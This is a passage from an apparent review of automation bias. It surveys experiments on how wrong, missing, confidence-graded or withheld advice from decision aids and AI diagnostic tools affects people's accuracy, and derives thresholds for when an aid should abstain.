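Experience reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, at least in mammography. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from an AI product but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the correct rating.

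| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

These differences compare wrong advice with correct advice, so they are upper limits on the harm from wrong advice, as long as correct advice did not make anyone less accurate and the mammograms were equally difficult. Even so, very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the advice was wrong.

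### Advice from recent AI systems

Unlike the older aids, language models can discuss a case and give reasons. A fluent explanation could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, or it could give an expert more chances to spot the error.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that listened to consultations and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, on cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The computer randomly assigned each case to be handled with or without the assistant. The physician's top three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant and 62.3 percent without it.

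The assistant also ran in the background when physicians could not see it, so the researchers could count how often physicians working alone gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. When the AI was wrong, physicians matched its diagnosis in 38.8 percent of consultations without seeing its suggestions and in 55.8 percent when they could see them. Without the hidden comparison, the 55.8 percent would have looked like the share of consultations in which the AI had misled the physician. In difficult cases, people and software can make the same mistake independently because the same symptoms point both to the wrong disease.

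The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with both no effect and odds of making the AI's mistake about five times as high. The assistant used GPT-4o, which later models have long surpassed, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes it. Newer models should make fewer diagnostic mistakes, but that doesn't tell us how often physicians would follow the remaining ones. Physicians knew in each consultation whether they had the assistant, so none lost it unexpectedly.

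In pathology, advice can be partly wrong, and people can partly follow it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, which provided the baseline, and repeated the task two weeks later with AI estimates. AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7 percent of cases wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment.

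The experts gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one. Suppose an expert correctly estimates 40 percent and the AI suggests 60. With equal weights, the final answer is 50, so the expert takes on half of the AI's error. An operator choosing a repair order cannot compromise like this, because repairing a blocked valve does not fix a leak. In pathology, time pressure did not make experts abandon correct answers more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7 percent rate is not comparable with the 43 percent who followed AFIRA in Berlin, because it includes only cases that the expert had first got right and depends on how often the AI was wrong.

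Other recent results agree on the direction of the difference but don't allow a precise comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to well below the baseline. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased answers greatly reduced this benefit, which is not the same as causing harm. A list whose first diagnosis is wrong may do less damage than a single wrong diagnosis, because the right one can appear further down.

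### Do higher degrees of automation bring larger losses?

The icing pilots did worse with wrong commands than with wrong information about the ice. The lumberjack effect would predict this, because a command display does more of the pilot's work. The main evidence for the effect is the 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, which combined studies that varied the degree of automation. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, explains that the degree rises when automation takes over a later stage of the work, such as deciding instead of assessing the situation, or does more within a stage. For example, a collision-avoidance display that shows a command to climb has a higher degree of automation than one that shows all nearby aircraft.

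Wickens illustrates the effect with an experiment in which students moved a robotic arm. One version of the automation drew a line showing the correct path, and another also steered the arm along it. Both worked perfectly during practice and the first six trials. On the seventh, the automation had the wrong coordinates, so the line led the arm into a table, and the warning about nearby hazards also failed. Automatic steering gave the best results on the earlier trials but the worst on the seventh. The line alone improved performance over manual control when it was correct and hurt it little when it was wrong.

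Wickens favours the explanation that people with more automation know less about the current situation. The meta-analysis found such a relationship, but Wickens describes it as weak and notes that it does not prove causation. In another experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to resolve conflicts. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought an aircraft too close to a third one. Performance fell considerably at this first failure, but much less among those who could check the recommendation against a display of the aircraft's altitudes.

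A related pattern appears when an aid becomes more convincing without taking over more of the decision. In Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, 56 people looked for an object among 48 in a room, with or without cues in a headset. The simplest model of such a search is:

Search time without a cue = a + nT/2

Search time with a correct cue = a + T

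Here n is the number of other objects, T is the time needed to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. In an earlier experiment, T was about a third of a second. If a cue points to the wrong object, a careful searcher should therefore lose little more than that before starting an ordinary search. Most of the potential harm comes from people who accept the object without looking closely. For one group, 17 percent of the cues were wrong. The most effective cue was also the one that people most often followed without checking.

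The lumberjack effect is most disputed for professional plant operators. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator with different degrees of automation, and did not find the predicted trade-off between better routine performance and worse performance after a failure. They concluded that the trade-off might not apply to complex work. Operators work in crews, follow procedures and have many sources of information besides the automation, all of which could compensate for doing less themselves.

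Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test because the fault was in a relief valve and not in the automation, routine performance was not measured, and the experiment might have been too small to detect the effect. The objection about the valve is important because, although a valve may also break in AutoCAMS, the aid fails at the same time in the critical trials. If the automation keeps working, operators may never need the knowledge of the plant that they are supposed to have lost through automation. The nuclear result is therefore a reason not to assume that laboratory losses carry over to control rooms, but it is only weak evidence that they do not.

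The dispute is about how losses change as automation takes over more of the work, so neither side's position settles whether wrong advice is worse than missing advice. An aid at any degree of automation can be wrong or missing. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, a more automated aid might do no more harm than a simple one when it fails in a control room, but a wrong diagnosis could still mislead operators more than a missing one. If Wickens and colleagues are right, both kinds of failure could do more harm as the degree of automation rises. Losses grew with the degree of automation both in the robotic-arm experiment, where the automation gave wrong guidance, and in Le Blanc's chemical plant, where people had to take over from automatic control that had failed.

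### The direction and the size of the harm

The table compares the experiments that have an error rate for wrong advice and another for people without the aid. Its last column gives the share of people or cases free of the error without the aid that wrong advice turned into errors:

Share misled = (error rate with wrong advice − error rate without aid) ÷ (100% − error rate without aid)

This corrects for the difficulty of the task, because advice cannot spoil an answer that would have been wrong anyway.

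| Experiment and error | Without aid | Wrong advice | Share misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bragg and colleagues: stall in icing | 30% | 89% | 84% |
| Skitka: wrong response in simulated flight | about 0% | 65% | 65% |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*: safe drug withheld | 7% | 64% | 61% |
| *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*: dangerous drug missed | 49% | 78% | 56% |
| Manzey and colleagues: wrong first repair in AutoCAMS | 7% | at least 43% | at least 38% |
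| Cusacovich and colleagues: same wrong diagnosis as the AI | 39% | 56% | 28% |
| *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*: revascularization recommended | 10% | 30% | 22% |

People made more errors with wrong advice than without the aid in every row, although the difference in the consultations with AI could be due to chance. This direction holds for students and professionals, and for aids as different as a cockpit display and a language model. The size of the effect does not generalise, as the share misled ranges from 22 to 84 percent across the experiments. The two prescribing errors increased by 57 and 29 points, but the shares misled are similar, so most of the difference between the increases comes from how hard the dangerous drug was to spot unaided.

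Professional training does not explain the range either, since commercial pilots are at the top of the table and doctors are at the bottom. The pilots had to act within moments, with little time to check. The doctors had the whole trace in front of them, and recommending an invasive procedure based on a computer reading is a serious step. A plant operator has time to compare readings during a slow leak, but may not during a rapid rise in pressure.

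There is much less evidence on wrong versus missing advice than on wrong advice versus no aid. Skitka's experiment also supports the finding that wrong advice does more harm than missing advice, while the controllers showed a marginal trend the other way. In both studies, though, the missing advice was a silent miss, so the direction has to be inferred for professionals who see an alarm but unexpectedly get no diagnosis. The table implies that a wrong diagnosis will harm them more than a missing one if they can still find faults about as well as colleagues who never had the aid. The Berlin students could still do this after two hours with AFIRA, but an operator who has relied on an aid for ten years may not be able to, and would then probably fail to find the fault whether the diagnosis was wrong or missing.

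## Does showing the aid's confidence prevent the harm?

The confidence display that Wickens and colleagues recommended in 2015 can help only if the aid gives wrong diagnoses lower confidence values than correct ones, and operators understand the values and act on them. Engineers can check the values by running the aid on past faults with known causes, but testing whether operators use them well requires experiments with people.

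### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Suppose an aid diagnoses 90 of every 100 faults correctly and displays "90 percent" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but the display doesn't help an operator decide which diagnoses to check, because the ten wrong ones carry the same value as the rest. The aid lacks discrimination, the ability to give right and wrong answers different confidence values.

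Now suppose another aid is also right 90 times in 100, but displays high confidence for 80 faults and low confidence for 20.

| Displayed confidence | Diagnoses | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| 58% | 20 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| All | 100 | 90.0 | 10.0 |

This aid is calibrated too. On average it gives a warning for 8.4 of its 10 errors, but the other 1.6 look as trustworthy as any correct diagnosis.

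A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher confidence value than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the aid that always displays 90 percent and about 0.86 for the aid in the table. If that aid displayed 80 and 30 percent instead of 98 and 58, its calibration would be poor but its discrimination would not change. Operators could learn from experience how often its diagnoses were correct at each value, but a value that never changes would not help them tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones.

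Even with good discrimination, a low-confidence diagnosis in this example is more likely to be right than wrong, so low confidence is a reason to check the diagnosis rather than reject it. If operators ignore the aid on all 20 low-confidence faults and diagnose them by hand with 90 percent accuracy, they make 2 errors, compared with the aid's 8.4. But faults that are hard for the aid to diagnose may also be hard for people. If operators get only half of them right by hand, they make 10 errors, more than if they had followed the aid.

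Showing high confidence can also make operators miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Suppose they used to check every diagnosis and caught half of the wrong ones. If they stop checking high-confidence diagnoses, they miss 0.8 of the 1.6 confident errors that they would have caught. That loss is small if they now catch most of the other 8.4 errors, which carry a warning. If the aid discriminated less well and only four of the ten errors carried a warning, operators would miss three confident errors that they used to catch.

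### Pilots who saw the confidence change

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, directly tested a confidence display on the icing problem, where wrong information had nearly tripled pilots' stall rate in Sarter's earlier experiment. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect ice and respond to it. The aid used a neural network, which is software that learns patterns from examples. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its current confidence.

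The pilots with the changing display stalled significantly less often. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their initial response when it did not work.

Pilots can use the overall reliability figure, like the unchanging "90 percent", to judge how much to trust the aid on average, but not whether to trust it on a particular approach. McGuirl and Sarter's comparison is therefore a test of what case-by-case information adds for people who already know the average. They found that it helped experienced professionals in a task where errors have serious consequences.

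The reversals suggest that the display helped partly by prompting pilots who had responded to the wrong kind of ice to switch responses in time to recover. A drop in the aid's confidence gives a pilot reason to suspect the diagnosis when the aircraft does not respond as expected. Operators in AutoCAMS could also notice a wrong repair, because the alarm stayed red, but they had to wait 60 seconds to find out. An aid that revised its confidence as new readings arrived might prompt them to reconsider sooner.

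Both groups of pilots had the aid, so the comparison can't show whether the display removed the harm of wrong advice or only reduced it. Testing this would require a third group flying the same approaches without the aid.

### Alarms that signal likelihood

Researchers have studied a simpler kind of confidence display in alarm systems. An ordinary alarm has one threshold and sounds when the evidence of a fault exceeds it. A likelihood alarm has at least two, so weak evidence produces a warning and strong evidence produces an alarm.

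Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared an ordinary alarm with a likelihood alarm, which shows how strong the signs of a fault are. The 60 participants worked in a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered chemicals and decided every eight seconds whether to repair a container whose contents might be faulty. Half had the ordinary alarm, which was red. The other half had the likelihood alarm, which showed the strongest signs in red and weaker ones in amber with the message that the molecular weight was "possibly too high". Both systems gave 68 alerts per 100 containers. The likelihood alarm showed 16 of these in red, of which 14 were correct, and 52 in amber.

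Half of the participants in each group could open a picture that showed whether the container was faulty. The others had to decide from the alert alone. The table shows how they responded.

| Response | Ordinary red alarm | Likelihood system, red | Likelihood system, amber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, no picture available | about 70% | 99% | 31% |
| Repaired without opening the picture | 1% | 63% | 1% |
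| Opened the picture | 92% | 37% | 92% |

People understood the colours and acted on them. Without the picture, they made fewer wrong decisions with the likelihood system than with an ordinary alarm. With the picture, both groups made equally few, because nearly everyone with an ordinary alarm checked everything. The likelihood system still helped participants who had the picture complete more chemical orders, because they spent less time checking red alarms.

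When checking is easy, showing confidence may mainly save time. The picture in this experiment was quick to open and left no doubt. In a real plant, where a check takes longer and can be inconclusive, people with an ordinary alarm would probably check less often, and knowing where to look might prevent more errors. High confidence also has a drawback, since participants checked only 37 percent of red alarms even though two in 16 were false.

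A later Berlin experiment, with 60 students and no way to check, asked whether more levels would help more. It compared four systems:

| System | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary alarm, low threshold | 43% |
| Three levels | Alarms 88%, warnings 29% |
| Four levels | Alarms 88%, stronger warnings 50%, weaker warnings 18% |
| Ordinary alarm, higher threshold | 69% |

The four-level system helped students tell faulty containers from good ones significantly better than the ordinary low-threshold alarm did, but the three-level system did not. The ordinary alarm with the higher threshold produced the best results. Students using it missed the fewest faults, even though the alarm itself missed more than the other systems did. They repaired a container whenever the alarm sounded and only then, whereas students with the low-threshold alarm ignored many correct alarms along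 with the false ones.

Many students in effect treated the four-level display as a yes/no alarm with a higher threshold. Ten of the 14 who had it ignored nearly all the weaker warnings, and half responded to nearly all the stronger warnings as if they were alarms.

Cockpit experiments have been less encouraging. Colcombe's dissertation describes four in which participants received alerts about nearby aircraft while tracking a target or holding information in memory. Lower alert thresholds caused more false alarms and made people worse at the tracking or memory task. Alerts with three levels instead of two did not offset this decline.

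All of these systems signalled whether there was a fault, not which fault it was. Someone who doubts an alarm only has to consider that nothing is wrong, whereas an AutoCAMS operator who doubts a diagnosis has eight other malfunctions to consider, so a warning that the aid may be wrong leaves more work to do. Graded alerts also don't help when the aid misses a fault and the display stays green.

### Graded advice and yes/no advice

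Numbers can convey confidence more finely than colours, but people may not use the extra detail. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, cite six earlier studies in which people did better with graded than with yes/no cues, and two that found no benefit. In their own experiments, participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, which was difficult because the colours were split 52 to 48 percent.

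Participants made 100 judgements alone and 100 with an aid, after practising both. They knew the aid was right 93 percent of the time. In the first experiment, the aid gave a colour and a rating, such as "Orange 2.14", and participants learned that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be correct. In the second experiment, new participants saw only the colour. The third experiment repeated the first with a points system. Each experiment had 36 participants after exclusions.

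The ratings were very informative. The aid drew its evidence from a bell curve centred on 1.5 for orange images and −1.5 for blue ones, with a standard deviation of 1. A positive value produced the answer "orange" and a negative one "blue", and the rating r was the value without its sign. If the two colours are equally common, then:

Chance that the aid is right = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−3r))

A rating of 2.14 means the aid is right 99.8 percent of the time, and a rating of 0.3 means about 71 percent. Ratings below 1 occur in about 30 percent of trials, and those trials contain about 91 percent of the aid's errors. The ratings separate correct from wrong diagnoses better than those in the invented example of 100 diagnoses, so uninformative ratings can't explain a poor result.

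Participants nevertheless gained nothing measurable from them. Bartlett and McCarley measured performance with the detection score d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Sensitivity, d′, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where a hit is an orange image called orange, a false alarm is a blue image called orange, and z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 when it showed confidence ratings and by 0.55 when it gave only yes/no advice. The difference of 0.07 was not credible, with a 95 percent interval from 0.27 in favour of the ratings to 0.41 in favour of yes/no advice. When participants earned points for correct answers, the gain with ratings was 0.58, which was also not credibly different from the gain with yes/no advice.

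In the first experiment, participants were about 84 percent accurate alone and 90 percent accurate with the aid, as calculated from average hit and false-alarm rates. They would have reached 93 percent by always copying the aid. If their own errors were unrelated to the aid's, they could have reached about 96 percent by copying it when the rating was above 0.5 and using their own judgment otherwise.

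Bartlett and McCarley compared the participants' scores with those that seven strategies would have produced. The table gives the difference for six of them, with all three experiments combined.

| Strategy | How it combines the two judgements | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the evidence, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the evidence equally | +0.92 |
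| Optimal contingent criterion | Requires the right amount less evidence for the answer the aid recommends | +0.69 |
| Best decides | Always follows whichever judge is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Defers to the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

Only the two weighting strategies need the ratings. Participants fell about a point short of what the ratings made possible, and the interval around the difference between the first two experiments allows a benefit of at most about 0.27. The groups came from separate experiments rather than from random assignment within one, but the procedure was otherwise the same and the third experiment confirmed the result. Participants therefore did not come close to making full use of the ratings, though they may have benefited slightly.

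The scores came closest to those of probability matching, but participants did not follow the aid as often as that strategy requires. Bartlett and McCarley think participants more likely shifted towards the aid's answer, but only about half as far as they should have. The participants' main problem was relying too little on the aid, the opposite of automation bias. The aid's confidence ratings could have reduced both too little and too much reliance by showing participants when to defer and when not to.

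A number such as 2.14 is hard to interpret without knowing the formula behind it. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, therefore tried other formats with the same kind of images and a 93-percent-reliable aid. Some participants saw the raw value, some a likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is for one colour than for the other) and some a confidence rating. In a further experiment, participants saw the aid's confidence in words, either alone or with a visual scale. Performance was similar in every format and still well below the ideal, so better wording alone seems unlikely to solve the problem.

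People used amber warnings and the changing confidence shown in an aircraft simulator, but not the confidence ratings in a coloured-dot task. Bartlett and McCarley suggest that participants ignored the ratings to save effort, since using them meant remembering a number and weighing it against their own impression. An amber light calls for a simpler decision. The tasks also differed in how people could check the aid. In Wiczorek and Manzey's plant, a participant who doubted an alert could open a picture, and in the icing simulator a pilot could try another response. In the dot task, a participant who doubted the aid could only look at the same dots again.

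If this explanation is right, showing the aid's confidence is most useful for directing people's checks. AutoCAMS operators should then benefit more than the people judging dots, because they can open readings to check a diagnosis. But the experiments differ in too many ways to establish this. A fair test would give AutoCAMS operators the same mixture of correct and wrong diagnoses, with and without confidence values, and compare both their checks and their repairs.

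### Doubt from clinical aids and language models

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that people trusted a decision aid for breast cancer care less, and agreed with it less often, when its confidence was low. This fits the idea that an aid's low confidence makes people more careful.

They also took longer to reach a diagnosis. High confidence raised their trust slightly, and *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* warns that high confidence can encourage people to accept advice without assessing it.

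Lower agreement is an improvement only if the additional advice people reject is mainly wrong. Suppose expressing doubt lowers acceptance of wrong answers from 50 to 30 percent, and of right answers from 95 to 85 percent. Among 100 answers, 90 of them right, people accept 2 fewer wrong answers but reject 9 more right ones. If they can find the answer themselves, they lose only time on those 9. If they can't, the doubt does more harm than good. Readers can't distinguish these outcomes if an experiment reports only overall agreement.

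Language models can also express doubt about any answer. An alarm's likelihood level comes from a measured signal and a threshold set by engineers, but a language model generates its confidence figure as part of its text. Nothing guarantees that 80 percent of the answers it labels "80 percent sure" are correct. Before relying on these figures in a control room, engineers would have to run the model on faults with known causes and count how many answers were correct at each stated confidence level. They would have to repeat the test for a new model or a different plant, because calibration on one set of faults may not carry over to another.

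Users might not benefit from seeing a model's confidence, even if it is well calibrated. The experiments with coloured dots found no benefit from expressing the aid's confidence in words, although that confidence was informative. A model that adds a cautious phrase to every answer would be even less useful, because its users could not tell the doubtful answers from the rest.

### Showing the data instead

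A confidence display can't expose errors an aid makes with high confidence. The alternative is to show operators the data behind the advice in a form that makes it easy to see when the two conflict. Wickens calls this transparency, a term that also covers explanations of what the automation is doing and why.

Wickens presents showing the aid's confidence as a possible "free lunch". Designers can limit the damage from a failure by giving the automation less of the work, but they also lose some of its benefit when it is correct. If the damage comes from operators' poor knowledge of the situation, a display that restores this knowledge should reduce the damage without reducing the benefit.

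*Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* (Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tested the altitude display that Wickens credits with protecting air traffic controllers when an aid first fails. An ordinary radar screen shows aircraft from above, which makes it hard to picture how they climb and descend. The vertical display adds a side view that plots altitude against distance along the route. When the aid recommends a climb, the controller can see whether the new path would pass too close to another aircraft.

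While the aid was correct, it improved conflict resolution by 13.7 percent and lowered workload by 46.4 percent compared with manual work. Trapsilawati and colleagues report that the vertical display offset the fall in performance by 30 percent at the aid's first failure, when its advice would have caused a second conflict. This could mean 30 percentage points or only 30 percent of the loss, which would leave most of the harm in place. Wickens, one of the researchers, pools this experiment with a related one and describes the reduction as large.

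In the pooled data, the display also slightly improved routine performance, when the aid was correct. With the display, controllers answered more questions about the traffic correctly, such as how high one aircraft was relative to another. This supports the idea that the display helped by improving their knowledge of the situation, although it could also have helped simply by showing them the second conflict when they made their decision.

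The experiment is more relevant to wrong advice than the alarm studies are, because the aid made a specific recommendation and its first failure was unexpected. It did not include a confidence display, so it can't show whether that or the vertical display works better. It also did not test the vertical display with automation that only assesses the situation, and Wickens notes that this remains to be done.

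Many of the Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it, so data displays have to do more than make readings available. The students had to compare the readings themselves, whereas the vertical display makes the comparison for the controller by showing the recommended path and the other aircraft together.

A plant display could do something similar. In the earlier example, where the aid wrongly diagnosed a blocked oxygen valve as a leak, the display could plot the tank level that a leak would produce alongside the actual level. The two lines should run together if there is a leak, but with a blocked valve the actual level would stay nearly flat while the expected level fell. The operator would not have to work out the difference from the flow meter. This would expose the wrong diagnosis even if the aid displayed 98 percent confidence, provided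 the tank sensor worked.

Drawing the expected line requires a model of how each fault affects the plant, and the operator still needs time to look at the line. Confidence values could help the operator decide which diagnoses to examine for longer. If the aid stopped giving diagnoses, the confidence values would disappear too, but the plant data would remain on the screen.

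## When should an aid give its best guess, and when should it stay silent?

If an aid estimates its own confidence, designers can have it abstain, which means that it gives no diagnosis when its confidence is too low. Abstention spares operators some wrong diagnoses but also withholds some correct ones. The designer therefore has to decide how low the confidence must fall before the aid abstains.

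### The break-even confidence

Suppose the only aim is for operators to diagnose as many faults correctly as possible. Let c be the probability that the aid's diagnosis is right, and let A_correct, A_wrong and A_none be operators' accuracy with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. If the aid displays its diagnosis, their expected accuracy is:

c × A_correct + (1 − c) × A_wrong

If the aid stays silent, their accuracy is A_none. Displaying the diagnosis is better when the first value is higher than the second, which is the case when:

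c > (A_none − A_wrong) ÷ (A_correct − A_wrong)

The numerator is how much wrong advice lowers accuracy compared with silence. The denominator is that loss plus the accuracy gained from correct advice. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The larger the loss relative to the gain, the closer the threshold gets to 1.

For example, in the first Berlin experiment by Manzey and colleagues, accuracy was about 1.00 with correct advice. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault, accuracy was at most 0.571, compared with 0.929 in the manual group for the same fault.

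(0.929 − 0.571) ÷ (1.00 − 0.571) ≈ 0.83

Wrong advice cost about 36 points and correct advice added about 7, so the aid should display a diagnosis only if it is at least 83 percent likely to be right. AFIRA was right for 18 of 19 faults, or 95 percent, so displaying every diagnosis was better on average than displaying none. Withholding some diagnoses could have improved the result only if AFIRA's confidence had been lower for the one wrong diagnosis than for the others.

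The threshold changes a great deal if operators have already seen the aid fail. In the second Berlin experiment, only 4.5 percent of the students who had seen it fail followed the last wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped once students had rejected the diagnosis, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have found the real fault. If they had done as well as the manual group, A_wrong would be 0.955 × 0.929, or 0.887. If they had all found it, A_wrong would be 0.955, which is above the manual group's 0.929, and under the formula the aid should display a diagnosis at any confidence. But wrong advice would then have to help people, which it could do only by ruling out one of the nine malfunctions.

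| Illustration | A_correct | A_none | A_wrong | Display if confidence is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure, everyone who rejects the diagnosis finds the fault | 1.00 | 0.929 | 0.571 | 0.83 |
| Earlier failure, everyone who rejects the diagnosis finds the fault | 1.00 | 0.929 | 0.955 | Any value |
| Earlier failure, those who reject the diagnosis do as well as the manual group | 1.00 | 0.929 | 0.887 | 0.37 |
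| First failure, invented fault that half of people find by hand | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.30 |

These thresholds are too rough to copy into a real aid. They combine data from different groups of students, and those in the second and third rows also combine data from two experiments. The first two rows use upper limits for A_wrong, so their thresholds are probably too low.

The last row assumes that 57.1 percent of people reject the wrong diagnosis and that half of those find the fault. In that case, displaying a guess that is right only 40 percent of the time is better than staying silent. An aid that stays silent on the faults that are hardest for everyone may therefore withhold useful guesses.

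### Costs, time and workload

Accuracy counts every error equally, but a needless repair to a sensor is less serious than a repair that shuts off the oxygen. The same formula works with losses in place of accuracy:

c > (loss with wrong advice − loss with none) ÷ (loss with wrong advice − loss with correct advice)

The invented delays used earlier were 50 seconds with no diagnosis and 130 seconds after following a wrong one. If correct advice cuts the delay to 20 seconds, delay is the only loss, and the operator always follows the aid, the threshold is 80 ÷ 110, or 0.73. If the wrong repair also does damage that the plant's owners consider as bad as 300 seconds of delay, the threshold rises to 380 ÷ 410, or 0.93.

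In the time-of-day study by Clegg and colleagues, the threshold depends on which outcome is used. The study's averages give a threshold of 0.68 for the accuracy of repairs and 0.51 for the time the system spent out of range. Both are probably too high because the two failures always came in the same order. Even so, a designer who cares mainly about keeping the plant in range would have the aid abstain less often than one who cares mainly about correct repairs.

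A heavy workload can justify either a lower or a higher confidence threshold for giving advice. When several alarms are active, a doubtful suggestion may be better than leaving the operator to do the whole diagnosis. But a busy operator is also less likely to check the suggestion.

The formula also treats the three accuracies as fixed, although operators will adapt to an aid that abstains. If the aid shows only its more certain diagnoses, they will be right more often, and operators will have good reason to check them less. Each of the few remaining errors could then mislead more operators. A_none may change too, because it depends on what operators think the silence means.

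### When people know that the aid is abstaining

An empty box beside a red alarm could mean that the aid has broken down, is still calculating or is too unsure to give a diagnosis. An operator who can't tell which may lose time waiting. If the aid displays a message such as "No diagnosis: readings fit several faults", the operator knows that it's time to start looking and that the fault may be difficult.

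An early experiment on such messages had encouraging results. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI model had been too uncertain to classify any of them. Participants saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred to them, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both.

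Participants were right 58.4 percent of the time with no message and 61.9 percent when they knew only that the AI had deferred, a statistically significant improvement. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made people expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. This is a guess, because they didn't measure concentration or viewing time.

Showing the uncertain prediction made people less accurate overall. When it appeared alone, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points if it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points if it was wrong. With effects of that size, showing a prediction improves accuracy on average only if its chance of being right is above 8.7 ÷ (8.7 + 5.1), or 63 percent. The model was right for only half of the photographs in the experiment, and for 57.7 percent of all the test photographs on which it deferred, so withholding its predictions was the better policy.

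The photographs the model got wrong also tended to be harder for people. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right 66.3 percent of the time where the model was right, but only 50.5 percent where it was wrong, which is no better than chance. Abstention kept wrong predictions from misleading participants, but the photographs were still hard to judge.

A later experiment with professionals found that telling people that an aid is abstaining can itself cause errors. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. The clinicians decided which of three matching treatments to give.

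Each participant treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw the AI's prediction for every condition. The other saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of the few correct ones withheld from the second group.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld, with a message |
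|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given, as a share of those not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed, as a share of those needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about their original level, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they had without AI. Overall accuracy was 55 percent, not significantly below the 62 percent baseline. Jabbour and colleagues compared each group with that baseline but did not compare the groups with each other, so the gain from 50 to 55 percent is less certain than the harm from the wrong predictions.

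When the AI showed no prediction for a condition, the clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had been required to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision aid at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to compare these groups reliably.

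An AutoCAMS operator is less likely to take the aid's silence to mean that nothing is wrong, because the red alarm shows that there is a problem even when the aid has no diagnosis. The risk is greater in a plant where several faults can occur together. If an aid names a blocked oxygen valve but gives no diagnosis for the nitrogen supply, the operator may repair the valve and assume that the nitrogen supply is fine. The aid should therefore name the part of the plant it has not diagnosed.

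The clinical experiment also gave abstention an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real aid has only its own estimates, so it would display some wrong predictions and withhold more of the correct ones.

Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. For one group, the adviser displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option.

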